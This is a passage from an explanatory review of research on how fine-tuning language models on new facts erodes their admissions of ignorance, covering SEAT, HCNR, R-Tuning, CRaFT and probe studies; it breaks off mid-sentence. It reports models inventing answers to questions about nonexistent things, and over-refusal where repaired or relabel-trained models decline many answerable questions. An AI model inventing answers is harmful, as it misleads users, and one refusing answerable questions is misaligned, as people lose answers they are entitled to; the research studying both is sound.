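In *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models on a batch of new facts. Before the fine-tuning, the models declined questions about things they had never seen. Afterward, they made up answers to such questions. The paper illustrates the problem with a question about what Cardinal Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025, which was the death of Pope Francis. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model, should reply that it doesn't know, because Meta released it a year before the announcement.

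Shen's study tests more directly whether learning new facts weakens abstention, because its models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, already tended to abstain before the experiment. PaLM 2 did not, and Becker's model learned to refuse from the same data that taught it unfamiliar claims.

### From declining to inventing

The new facts came from three sources. PISTOL is a set of 20 contracts between made-up companies, with 20 questions about each contract. TOFU covers 200 fictitious authors, also with 20 questions each. The third is news from after the models' training data ended, such as Rosen Zhelyazkov becoming prime minister of Bulgaria in January 2025. Training continued until the models reproduced the answers almost perfectly. In the first version of the paper, the word overlap with the stored answers was at least 0.985 out of 1 for every method.

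One test question was about the length of the warranty in a contract between Kbyymf SA and Fcgqkv Ltd that was not used for training. The original Llama replied that it had no access to such a contract and that the names looked fictional. After full fine-tuning on other contracts, it answered "5." Another question was about when Jaime Vasquez, a fictional author in the TOFU dataset, recognised his inclination towards writing. The original Llama replied that it could find no information about him, but after training on contracts it answered "16."

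For the main test, Shen and colleagues used 187 questions about invented things, such as the rules of "the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq". They had confirmed beforehand that the original models admitted ignorance on questions of this kind. Human judges then rated the fine-tuned models' replies:

| Training method | Share of the 187 questions declined |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 |
| LoRA | 0 to 0.15 |
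| Experience replay | 0.49 to 0.81 |
| SEAT | 0.95 to 1.00 |

The ranges cover different models and training sets. LoRA gave little protection. Experience replay mixes examples of an old task, in this case abstaining, into the new training data. For each new fact, the researchers added one question that the original model could not answer, with an abstention as the target. This preserved much of the model's habit of abstaining, but at best it still failed to decline about 35 of the 187 questions. With SEAT, the researchers' own method, the model failed to decline nine or ten at most.

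### What counted as a good abstention

The judges passed a reply only if it stated clearly that the model did not know or could not answer, and also referred to the content of the question. "I do not know who wrote Harry Potter" was preferable to a bare "I don't know", so a model that declined every question with the same stock phrase could score badly. This makes little difference for full fine-tuning, because the published examples are clearly invented answers. It could matter for experience replay if some of the replies admitted ignorance correctly but in generic terms.

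The judging may also have favoured SEAT. The paper gives two replies that automatic matching missed but human judges accepted as abstentions. One responds to a question about who would decide the shipping method in an unknown contract. The model describes how such decisions usually work and says that the seller would choose a method based on its needs and budget, but it never says that it doesn't know. This reply should have failed under the written instructions, which rule out evasion and speculation. A single example cannot explain the gap between 0 and 0.95, but it makes the small differences near the top of the scale less reliable.

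The first version of the paper instead scored replies automatically by their similarity to a list of typical admissions of ignorance. The practical maximum was about 0.65, and a score below 0.5 usually meant that the model had not declined. Full fine-tuning scored between 0.29 and 0.47, and SEAT between 0.60 and 0.64. Both measures give the same main result.

### How SEAT works

SEAT stands for Sparse Entity-aware Tuning. Before training starts, it picks 80% of the model's parameters at random and freezes them. If $m$ is a list with a 1 for each trainable parameter and a 0 for each frozen one, every update has the form

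$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, m \odot \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The frozen parameters keep their original values throughout. Shen and colleagues made no attempt to choose parameters by their function.

The other part is called entity perturbation. Suppose a training question asks for the address of Wnzatj SAS in its contract with Jzrcws SA, and the answer is 941 Tncnje Way. SEAT makes a copy of the question in which random invented names replace the company names and the remaining words stay the same. The original model would decline this altered question, because it has never heard of the companies. A KL penalty then discourages the fine-tuned model from responding differently:

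$$L_{\text{SEAT}} = L_{\text{FT}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(y \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid \tilde{x})\big)\big].$$

$L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new facts, $\tilde{x}$ is a question with replaced names, and the researchers set $\gamma$ to 1. Kaplan's self-distillation applies its KL penalty to the training facts themselves, while SEAT applies its penalty and the ordinary loss to different questions. With SEAT, the model can therefore fully learn the address of Wnzatj SAS and still be penalised for inventing an address for a company that was not in its training data.

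Fine-tuning on a set of contracts with an answer to every question doesn't teach the model to treat an unknown company differently from a known one. The penalty adds this contrast through the altered questions. It uses the original model's probabilities as the target, so nobody has to write abstentions, but it requires extra memory and computing time.

Like experience replay, SEAT gives the model practice at declining during training. SEAT's practice questions are near copies of the training questions, while replay used a general mix of real and synthetic questions. Testing replay on SEAT's altered questions, with written abstentions as targets, would show how much of SEAT's advantage comes from the choice of questions.

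### Testing the two parts separately

When Shen and colleagues removed one part of SEAT at a time, the abstention score fell from 0.954 for the full method to 0.630 and 0.806 for the two reduced versions. Both reduced versions did far better than ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 0, but neither came close to the original model.

The first version of the paper reports more detail, on the similarity scale, for Llama trained on contracts:

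| Method | Invented things | Fictitious authors |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.293 | 0.397 |
| Mask only | 0.562 | 0.421 |
| Penalty with replaced names, no mask | 0.504 | 0.324 |
| Mask, penalty with original names | 0.562 | 0.421 |
| SEAT | 0.620 | 0.603 |

The two middle rows that use a mask are identical to three decimals, so either the penalty on the original names had no effect or someone copied one row from the other. The authors column is the harder test because names like Jaime Vasquez sound real. In that column, neither part did much by itself, and only the combination approached the maximum.

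The mask alone was also less reliable than it appears in this table. The first version compares masked with full fine-tuning in eight cases, covering two models, two training sets and two tests. The mask clearly helped in two, both with Llama on questions about invented things. In the other six, the scores differed by 0.04 or less, and the masked model did slightly worse in two of those. For Qwen, nearly all the improvement came from adding the penalty.

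### The drift hypothesis

Shen and colleagues hypothesize that a model declines a question when its activations fall in a region associated with not knowing. They chose the mask because they think abstention disappears when fine-tuning moves the activations out of that region, a movement they call drift.

Their evidence is a set of plots that reduce each question's activations to a few dimensions. In the original Llama, familiar facts were clearly separate from questions about the unseen contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on contracts, questions about the unseen authors overlapped with the familiar facts, and LoRA produced a similar overlap. Adding a mask improved the separation, and SEAT improved it further. Such plots discard most of the information in the activations, so two groups that overlap in a plot can still be distinguishable in the model. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't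 Know*, a 2025 paper on restoring lost honesty, argues that fine-tuned models keep this distinction internally but stop expressing it.

There is independent support for the assumption that abstention has a location among the activations. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a shared direction for abstention in three model families, distinct from the direction for refusing harmful requests. If readiness to abstain depends on such a direction $w$, the effect of drift has a limit. Let $h$ be the activations for a question before fine-tuning and $h'$ those afterwards. Then

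$$|w \cdot h' - w \cdot h| \le \|w\|\,\|h' - h\|.$$

A large change in readiness to abstain, on the left, therefore requires a large movement of the activations, on the right. But activations can also move a long way at right angles to $w$ without changing readiness to abstain. Shen and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion from their own bound, which they call intentionally modest. Keeping activations still would protect abstention, but the bound cannot show that drift caused the loss of abstention in their experiment.

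Harmless drift occurs in a related setting, the refusal of harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 fine-tuned models and found that the activations moved considerably even in models that refused as before.

The argument for the mask has a further gap. An appendix to the SEAT paper proves that one masked update can move the activations of layer $\ell$ by no more than

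$$\eta\, L_\ell\, \|M \nabla L\| \le \eta\, L_\ell\, \|\nabla L\|,$$

where $M$ applies the mask and $L_\ell$ measures how sensitive the layer is to changes in the parameters. The right-hand side is the limit for full fine-tuning. This comparison assumes the same learning rate for both methods, and the experiments did not use the same one. Full fine-tuning ran at 0.00001, while the masked runs used twice that for Llama and three times that for Qwen.

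If the gradient is spread evenly over the parameters, training a fifth of them reduces its length to $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%. Doubling the learning rate raises the limit on drift per step to 89% of the limit for full fine-tuning, and tripling it raises the limit to 134%. For Qwen, then, the proof allows the masked model to drift further per step than the fully fine-tuned one. The proof also doesn't limit the total drift over a run. SEAT nevertheless preserved Qwen's abstention, which again suggests that the penalty is the more important part for that model.

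The format of the contract data is a simpler explanation that could also account for much of the loss. Every question in the data has a definite answer, often only a word or a number, and the models may have learned to reply in that form to any question. Such a habit would produce replies like "5." and "16." Fine-tuning the same models on equally short answers that they already knew would help separate the effect of new facts from the effect of the format.

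### Easy cues and familiar facts

The 187 questions are easier to decline than the one about Farrell. Some contain words such as "imaginary" or "mythical", and the invented names are often obviously fake strings of letters, so a model could decline them by noticing the strange spelling. SEAT also trains models on random replacement names. High scores on these questions therefore do not guarantee that a model will decline a question about a real cardinal who was announced after the model's training data ended.

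The result for fictitious authors is more reassuring because their names look ordinary and the model had trained on contracts. But none of these tests resembles the payphone problem or Haiku's mistake about Karpathy, and fine-tuning might affect abstention on such questions differently.

Shen and colleagues also checked for over-refusal. SEAT's recall on ordinary facts was 0.991, but the test includes very easy questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Broader tests also suggest little over-refusal. After SEAT training on contracts, Llama's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA rose from 0.510 to 0.576, and its score on school mathematics slipped from 0.763 to 0.743. The model also still answered the questions it had trained on, so it distinguished the companies it had learned about from those it had not. Questions that the original model answered correctly only some of the time would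 be a harder test, because extra caution would lose the most correct answers there.

Both models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show whether larger models' tendency to abstain is more robust, or whether they need fewer updates to learn the same facts.

### Whether gentler training would have been enough

Shen and colleagues tuned the learning rates "for optimal performance". If that meant performance on the new facts, the comparison may make ordinary fine-tuning look more damaging than it has to be. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B to use software tools and compared two settings. The one with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. Choosing a setting by its new-task score alone would therefore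 have meant losing more of those abilities.

Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs that practitioners could check during training. How far the parameters had moved did not distinguish the runs that forgot a great deal from those that forgot little. This is a problem for any remedy based only on the size of the change, although Shen's hypothesis concerns activations rather than parameters. Joshi and colleagues tested general skills and refusals of harmful requests, but not admissions of ignorance.

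Lowering the learning rate throughout can also prevent the model from learning the facts. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B about the same fictitious authors that Shen used:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on the new authors | Average change on four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
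| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

FINCH, their method, changes only the learning rate. It sets

$$\eta_i = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L_i}},$$

where $L_i$ is a running average of the training loss at step $i$ and $\kappa$ is a constant. The model takes small steps while the new material is still surprising and larger ones as it becomes familiar. On TruthfulQA, ordinary fine-tuning cost the model 13.9 points and FINCH cost it 2.6. FINCH also preserved calibration better. It needs no mask, altered questions or copy of the original model, which makes it an attractive rival to SEAT, but these results do not show whether the model still declines questions about authors it has never met.

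### Stopping sooner

SEAT's experiments cannot show whether early stopping would have preserved abstention, because they do not compare stopping points. The *Don't Make It Up* workshop version added real-world data to the synthetic sets, and the later revision added the human judgements and more baselines, but neither added this comparison. The paper also does not give the number of epochs.

The models had learned nearly all the training facts, every one of which was new to them. PaLM 2 performed best before it had learned most of the unfamiliar facts, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its contracts wants the model to learn the new facts in them. Early stopping is useful here only if the model still declines unanswerable questions by the time it has learned those facts.

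Indirect evidence suggests that stopping training early may not preserve a chat model's ability to admit ignorance. Prashant and colleagues derive a limit on how much a model can forget in a single training step. With a constant learning rate, this limit is highest at the start, when the loss is large. In one of Joshi's runs, severe forgetting began so early that Joshi doubts fewer epochs would have prevented it. Refusals of harmful requests also weakened early in Cao and colleagues' runs, where on average about two-fifths of the eventual rise in harmful answers had appeared by step 25 of 200. Palit's small model lost access to old facts when it had learned almost none of the new ones.

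These studies measure other abilities, and abstention could change differently during training. Saved checkpoints from a run like Shen's would be enough to test this directly. For each checkpoint, a researcher would measure the share of new facts learned and the share of unknown questions declined, using both realistic names and random strings. If the model kept declining unknown questions until it had learned most of the facts, a practitioner could use a checkpoint from that stage. If it mostly stopped declining them within the first few dozen updates, no checkpoint would combine abstention with the new knowledge, and the training would have to change.

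## Whether fine-tuning erases the awareness of ignorance or only its expression

After full fine-tuning on new facts, Shen's chat models invented answers to all 187 questions about things that don't exist. Either the models had lost the ability to recognize that they lacked an answer, or they still had that ability but it no longer affected their responses. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* argues for the second explanation and proposes a repair based on it that requires few resources.

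### Evidence that the signal survives

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, which made it much worse at handling the false-premise questions in FalseQA. They then trained it further on data that teaches a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and its honesty score rebounded after only 60 updates. The researchers think most of the model's sense of what it knows must have survived the first fine-tuning, because so little training could hardly have rebuilt it.

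They also trained probes to tell FalseQA's unanswerable questions from its answerable ones. A probe trained on the fine-tuned model's activations did well at every layer. This is weak evidence by itself, because a new probe might only detect how false-premise questions are worded. They therefore trained another probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. This probe also did well, so the fine-tuned model must still encode the difference in much the same way. Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave the same result.

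These probes test whether a model can detect a false premise, such as a leopard having wings. A model could keep that ability and still lose the ability to tell which facts about real people it has learned.

### Finding and restoring the neurons

If fine-tuning damages only the expression of ignorance, undoing a well-chosen part of the training might repair it. The researchers' method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), first estimates how much each neuron matters. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix, and its importance is the average squared gradient of the loss:

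$$s = \mathbb{E}\big[(\partial L / \partial w)^2\big].$$

The researchers calculate this once on 128 honesty examples and once on 128 examples from the fine-tuning task. They then rank the neurons by

$$r = s_{\text{honesty}} \log \frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}.$$

A neuron with importance 4 for honesty and 1 for the task scores 5.5, while a neuron with importance 8 for honesty and 6 for the task scores 2.3. The first matters less for honesty, but restoring it should do less harm to the task.

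HCNR selects the top half of the neurons in each layer, then narrows the selection to the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed these neurons most. It resets the selected neurons, which make up 20% of the parameters, to their values before fine-tuning.

Because the restored neurons now operate alongside others that fine-tuning has changed, a second step adjusts the restored weights so that each layer responds to the honesty examples much as it originally did. Take an output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ whose two inputs are nearly equal on those examples. If fine-tuning raised $w_2$ by 0.3 and the task depends on that change, lowering the restored weight $w_1$ by 0.3 brings the output back to about its old value. HCNR uses second derivatives to calculate such corrections for many weights at once, without further training.

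### What the repair achieved and what it cost

The researchers tested HCNR on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used four fine-tuning datasets: HotpotQA, Natural Questions and the medical datasets MedMCQA and BioASQ. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B after HotpotQA training, with honesty scores averaged over five benchmarks. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its refusals that were correct. The refusal gap is the model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus its rate on answerable ones.

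| Repair | F1 | Refusal gap | HotpotQA accuracy | Added examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 points | 30.65% | – | – |
| Sample refusals in the prompt | 25.6 | 14.3 points | 30.65% | – | – |
| Refusals mixed into fine-tuning | 63.7 | 5.7 points | 29.15% | – | – |
| Supervised abstention training | 70.6 | 33.4 points | 27.05% | 5,000 | 8.8 min |
| DPO | 71.5 | 37.4 points | 29.00% | 5,000 | 42.8 min |
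| ORPO | 70.3 | 39.9 points | 29.60% | 9,000 | 31.0 min |
| HCNR | 72.8 | 42.6 points | 30.30% | 256 | 3.9 min |

DPO and ORPO train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. HCNR had the best honesty scores with far less data, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.35 points. After MedMCQA training it didn't lower accuracy at all, though accuracy there was only about 10% to begin with and had little room to fall. The main results don't show whether the repaired model declined any of the HotpotQA questions it would otherwise get wrong, which are probably the ones its owner would most want it to decline.

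F1 also rewards over-refusal. On a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a model that declines everything scores 67. FalseQA and UnknownBench's test of invented names are both evenly split in their original form. If the researchers kept that split, F1 and the refusal gap together imply these refusal rates:

| Llama 3.1 8B | False premises | Matched true premises | Invented things | Matched real things |
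|---|---|---|---|---|
| After HotpotQA training | 50% | 26% | 24% | 10% |
| After HCNR | 89% | 71% | 82% | 46% |

On FalseQA, the repaired model declined many more questions with false premises and many more with true ones, but showed little sign of telling the two apart any better. It did get better at distinguishing invented things from real ones, but it also declined nearly half of the matching questions about real things. HotpotQA accuracy does not measure these refusals of answerable questions.

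Much of the rebound after 60 updates could also be a general readiness to decline. The refusal gap on FalseQA fell from 23.3 to 20.9 points after supervised abstention training, even though F1 rose from 57 to 69.

According to the paper's abstract, 33.25% of the lost honesty was recovered. The main tables don't include the model before fine-tuning, but the figure cannot be the share of lost F1 recovered in the two runs they cover. In the HotpotQA run, F1 rose by 20.9 points. If that were a third of the loss, the original score would have been about 115, which is above the maximum of 100. The figure may instead be an average relative improvement, since F1 rose by 40% of its value before recovery in this run and by 28% in the MedMCQA run.

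The choice of neurons matters, but less than the method's name suggests. When the researchers restored randomly chosen neurons and kept the adjustment step, F1 after HotpotQA training reached 65.4, which achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. When they restored random neurons without the adjustment, F1 reached only 54.2.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict its hallucinations, and that these neurons were already predictive before chat training. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict and influence errors. But it also found that each set of selected neurons was a sample from a larger correlated group, and that no neuron was selected for all three datasets. Therefore, even if restoring particular neurons repairs a model's honesty, this doesn't show that honesty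 resides in those neurons.

### Why activation plots can show an overlap

*SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *Don't Make It Up*, includes plots that seem to contradict the probe results, because questions about unfamiliar authors overlap with familiar facts after fine-tuning.

The plots could show this overlap even if the signal survived. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and they chose those directions using only the 187 questions about invented things. The directions therefore show how unknown questions differ from one another, and may not include the one that separates unknown questions from known ones.

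For example, both groups might spread over 10 units along each of the two plotted directions. Their averages might be 2 units apart along a third, unplotted direction, with each group varying by only 0.2. The plot would show a single cloud, but a probe using the third direction would make almost no mistakes.

The plots also show final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its first word. These activations largely reflect what the model is about to write, so two questions it is about to answer may look alike there even if earlier activations distinguish them. Shen and colleagues provide plots for the other layers, but chose the directions for those plots in the same way.

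Cao and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests and found that fine-tuning affected two token positions differently. They trained probes on the original models to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the probes worked about as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. Training new probes on the fine-tuned models raised the 38% to 67%, so part of the signal at that position had changed form and part was missing even for new probes.

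Refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance involve different directions in a model's activations, so this result is only an analogy. It does show how one model can have both intact probe scores and collapsing activations. Shen's models may have lost some of the signal, because they learned a dataset of entirely new facts almost perfectly, but the plots alone aren't enough to tell whether they did.

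### Familiarity without abstention

A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Ferrando and colleagues had good reason to think that Gemma uses its components for known and unknown names, because changing those components changed whether it refused. They also found a possible mechanism. Turning up the "unknown" component reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which would make facts about the name harder to retrieve.

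Anthropic found in 2025 that the signal in Claude suppresses a default tendency to decline. When the researchers turned up the familiar-name components while asking about the unknown Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. However, turning up the unfamiliar-name components did not make the model refuse to answer about Michael Jordan.

If other chat models work similarly, fine-tuning could stop abstention in more than one way. It could weaken the default to abstain or strengthen the suppression of that default, and the model would still distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But training on contracts between companies with random-looking names might also make the familiar-name components respond to any such name, so the model would treat unfamiliar names as familiar.

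Some models can internally distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones but rarely abstain. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve chat models on 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. Probes separated real from invented names in all four model families, yet only Gemma 4 12B refused questions without intervention. Pushing that model's activations towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing them the other way cut refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero.

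In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction in another model, Gemma 2 2B, that detected invented names perfectly, but pushing the model along it made the model refuse less. A second detecting direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, but it was still about 83° from the direction the researchers used to produce refusals. That angle was almost the same before and after chat training. The researchers caution that the angle does not predict how easily a behaviour can be steered.

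*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether the model relies on Ferrando's components at their normal values. Steering the "unknown" component far beyond its normal range raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. Setting it to a high but normal value raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

They then swapped the "unknown" component's value between matched questions about known and unknown names. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown names. Giving known-name questions the value from their unknown-name matches reproduced 12% of that difference, and the reverse swap eliminated 7%. Neither effect was reliably different from zero. So the component can control abstention when strongly manipulated, but the model seems to rely on it little in ordinary use.

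A direction calculated from the average difference between known and unknown names had larger effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this direction reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, installing it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. Being able to read a signal, or even steer a model with it, therefore doesn't show what damaging that signal would do.

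The signal may also track whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether the result is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it strongly associates with him. They divided Llama 3 8B's wrong answers by how much each answer depended on the name in the question. Detection methods had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for errors with little connection to the name, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on strong associations.

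The same division predicted how well refusal training worked. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse, refusals reached 82% for the weakly connected errors but only 33% for the errors based on strong associations. Training can teach a model to refuse when its internal states already distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is much less effective when the two look alike internally.

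### A test for lost and suppressed signals

A frozen-probe test would be the best way to tell the two kinds of damage apart. Before fine-tuning, a practitioner trains a probe to separate questions the model can answer from similarly worded ones it cannot, with realistic names in both groups. After fine-tuning, they apply this probe unchanged to new questions and compare it with a probe trained on the fine-tuned model. Both probes should use activations from the end of the question and from just before the answer. Questions about facts the model learned during fine-tuning have to be relabeled as answerable.

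| Original probe | New probe | Likely explanation if the model has stopped abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal survives, but the model doesn't act on it |
| Fails | Works | The signal has changed form, or the new probe has learned the wording |
| Fails | Fails | The signal is lost, or too complex for a simple probe |

A short repair run can check whether the model can still use the signal. The practitioner trains the model to decline one kind of unknown question, then tests it on other kinds and on matched questions it can answer. If it declines mainly the unknown ones, it could still use the signal. If refusals rise equally on both, the training only made it more cautious. Li and Gu's model passed a similar test after ten updates on the payphone problem, since it still rarely declined solvable problems.

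If the signal survives, a repair like HCNR takes minutes and can be done after training, though the repaired model needs to be checked for over-refusal. If the signal is gone, a small repair cannot draw on it, so repeating the fine-tuning with protection such as SEAT's penalty is the better option. Both the frozen probe and HCNR require the original model's weights, so anyone planning to fine-tune should keep a copy.

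## Changing the target answers to match what the model knows

HCNR repairs a model after fine-tuning has damaged its honesty. Someone who controls the training data can instead change the answers before training. One way is to label questions the model gets wrong with "I don't know" or "I am unsure". Another is to keep the answers but remove the claims the model doesn't know.

### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used Meta's first LLaMA models. Those models are long outdated, but newer studies still use the R-Tuning method as a baseline. The pre-trained model first answers every training question once. The researchers compare its answers with those in the dataset and extend each training example with a question about whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. For example, if the model says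 that Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of Romania, the target becomes the correct answer, "Bulgaria", followed by "I am unsure". The researchers then fine-tune the model on these examples for one epoch with the ordinary loss.

They then tested LLaMA-7B on unanswerable questions, counting "unsure" as a refusal:

| Training of LLaMA-7B | Refused, false premises (FalseQA) | Refused, invented things |
|---|---|---|
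| Pre-training only | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.4% | 20.6% |
| R-Tuning | 96.6% | 99.2% |

These tests had no answerable questions as a control, but *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports a test that did. After a version of R-Tuning, Llama 3.2 3B was unsure about every question on invented things, but also about 94.5% of the matching questions on real things. The original LLaMA-7B may have been more selective, but its refusal rates alone can't show this.

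Signs of over-refusal had already appeared in 2023. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with phrases such as "The answer is unknown". On one set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B then answered 38 of every 100 correctly and 6 incorrectly, compared with 64 and 36 after ordinary fine-tuning. The results were much worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Even in subjects it had trained on, the model answered fewer than 10% of the questions and got about 4 per 100 right, compared with 33 after ordinary fine-tuning.

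### Models copy the answers attached to unfamiliar questions

Labels on ordinary trivia can affect replies about invented animals. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation. A model can't easily work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer such questions have. The best single guess for all of them is the distribution

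$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(y_i),$$

which gives each target answer $y$ a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If 70 of 100 unfamiliar questions have the target "I don't know", the best guess gives that reply a probability of 70%. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

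They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two versions of MMLU. In one, the target letters A to D were equally common for all questions. In the other, the targets for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while familiar questions still used all four letters. Both models tended to predict the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split among the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

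A second experiment used TriviaQA. When every training question kept its real answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their target, the model instead declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. The researchers then gave the same share of training questions an "I don't know" target, but chose them at random. That model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often, so it matters which questions get the "I don't know" target.

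This may explain why refusals had so little effect in Becker and colleagues' training sets with unfamiliar claims. Those sets also taught the model to respond confidently to unfamiliar material.

Kang's experiments cover questions that have answers. A model that has learned to decline unfamiliar questions might still answer a question that has a false premise about something familiar.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

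Relabelling can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that relabelling reduced accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions. They attribute the drop partly to similar questions having opposite labels.

Suppose a question counts as known if the model answers it correctly at least half the time. The model gives the length of one river correctly in six tries out of ten, so the training target for that question remains the correct answer. It gets a similar river right in only four tries out of ten, so the target becomes "I don't know". If the model's activations for the two questions are nearly identical, training pushes almost the same internal state towards both answering and declining. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs, with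 a cosine similarity above 0.97 between their activations.

Their method, CRaFT, also measures how certain the model is, for instance by how similar ten sampled answers are. It keeps the original answers to the questions the model gets right with the most certainty, and substitutes refusals for the answers to those it gets wrong with the least certainty. This separates the two groups, but it removes confident mistakes from the training data. The model is therefore not trained to decline the questions where it is most likely to mislead someone. Cheang and colleagues found that refusal training already worked poorly on errors that came from strong associations.

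### Labels that go out of date during training

The labels stay fixed during fine-tuning even though the model's knowledge changes. To measure that change, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the questions it knew best and then retested it on the whole dataset. On MMLU, it had improved on 69% of the questions it initially failed. That figure overstates the problem, because a rise from 20% to 21% in the probability of the right letter counts as an improvement, and random changes alone would produce many small rises.

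The results on TriviaQA are better evidence that training length matters:

| Examples in the trial run | 200 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initially unknown questions that improved | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 22.5% |

The first three figures may be largely sampling noise, since each question's score comes from only ten random answers. The last figure suggests that more labels become outdated in a longer run. On MMLU, however, the share stayed between 63% and 69% with no steady trend, and the researchers varied the number of examples, not the number of epochs.

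Long training should be a particular problem for R-Tuning's appended labels. The example about Parvanov trains the model to say both that he is Bulgarian and that it is unsure. Once the model has memorised the answer, the "unsure" label is wrong. PaLM 2's relabelled examples had only "I don't know" as the answer, so the model couldn't learn the missing answers from them, which may be why long training did it little harm.

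CRaFT deals with stale labels by dropping initially unknown questions that improve during the trial run. The table shows its results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, as shares of all questions:

| Training | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA declined | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | MMLU declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0% |
| Original answers | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% | 0% |
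| Standard relabelling | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-refusal, but here it declined more questions than standard relabelling and gave fewer right answers. It does better on their own score, which works out as

$$P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{wrong}} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{right, before}}}{P_{\text{wrong, before}}}.$$

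Llama 3 started with about two right answers for each wrong one, so the score deducts two right answers for each wrong answer. CRaFT scores 34.0 on MMLU, compared with 20.4 for standard relabelling. If each wrong answer cancelled only one right answer, the scores would be nearly equal, at 43.7 and 42.3. In both methods' training sets, four-fifths of the targets were "I don't know", which probably encouraged over-refusal.

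### Graded labels and cleaner training sets

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the method introduced in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, replaces the split between known and unknown with a score. The base model answers each training question five times, with different solved examples in the prompt, and another model judges the answers. If $K$ is the share of right answers, the training loss for that question is multiplied by

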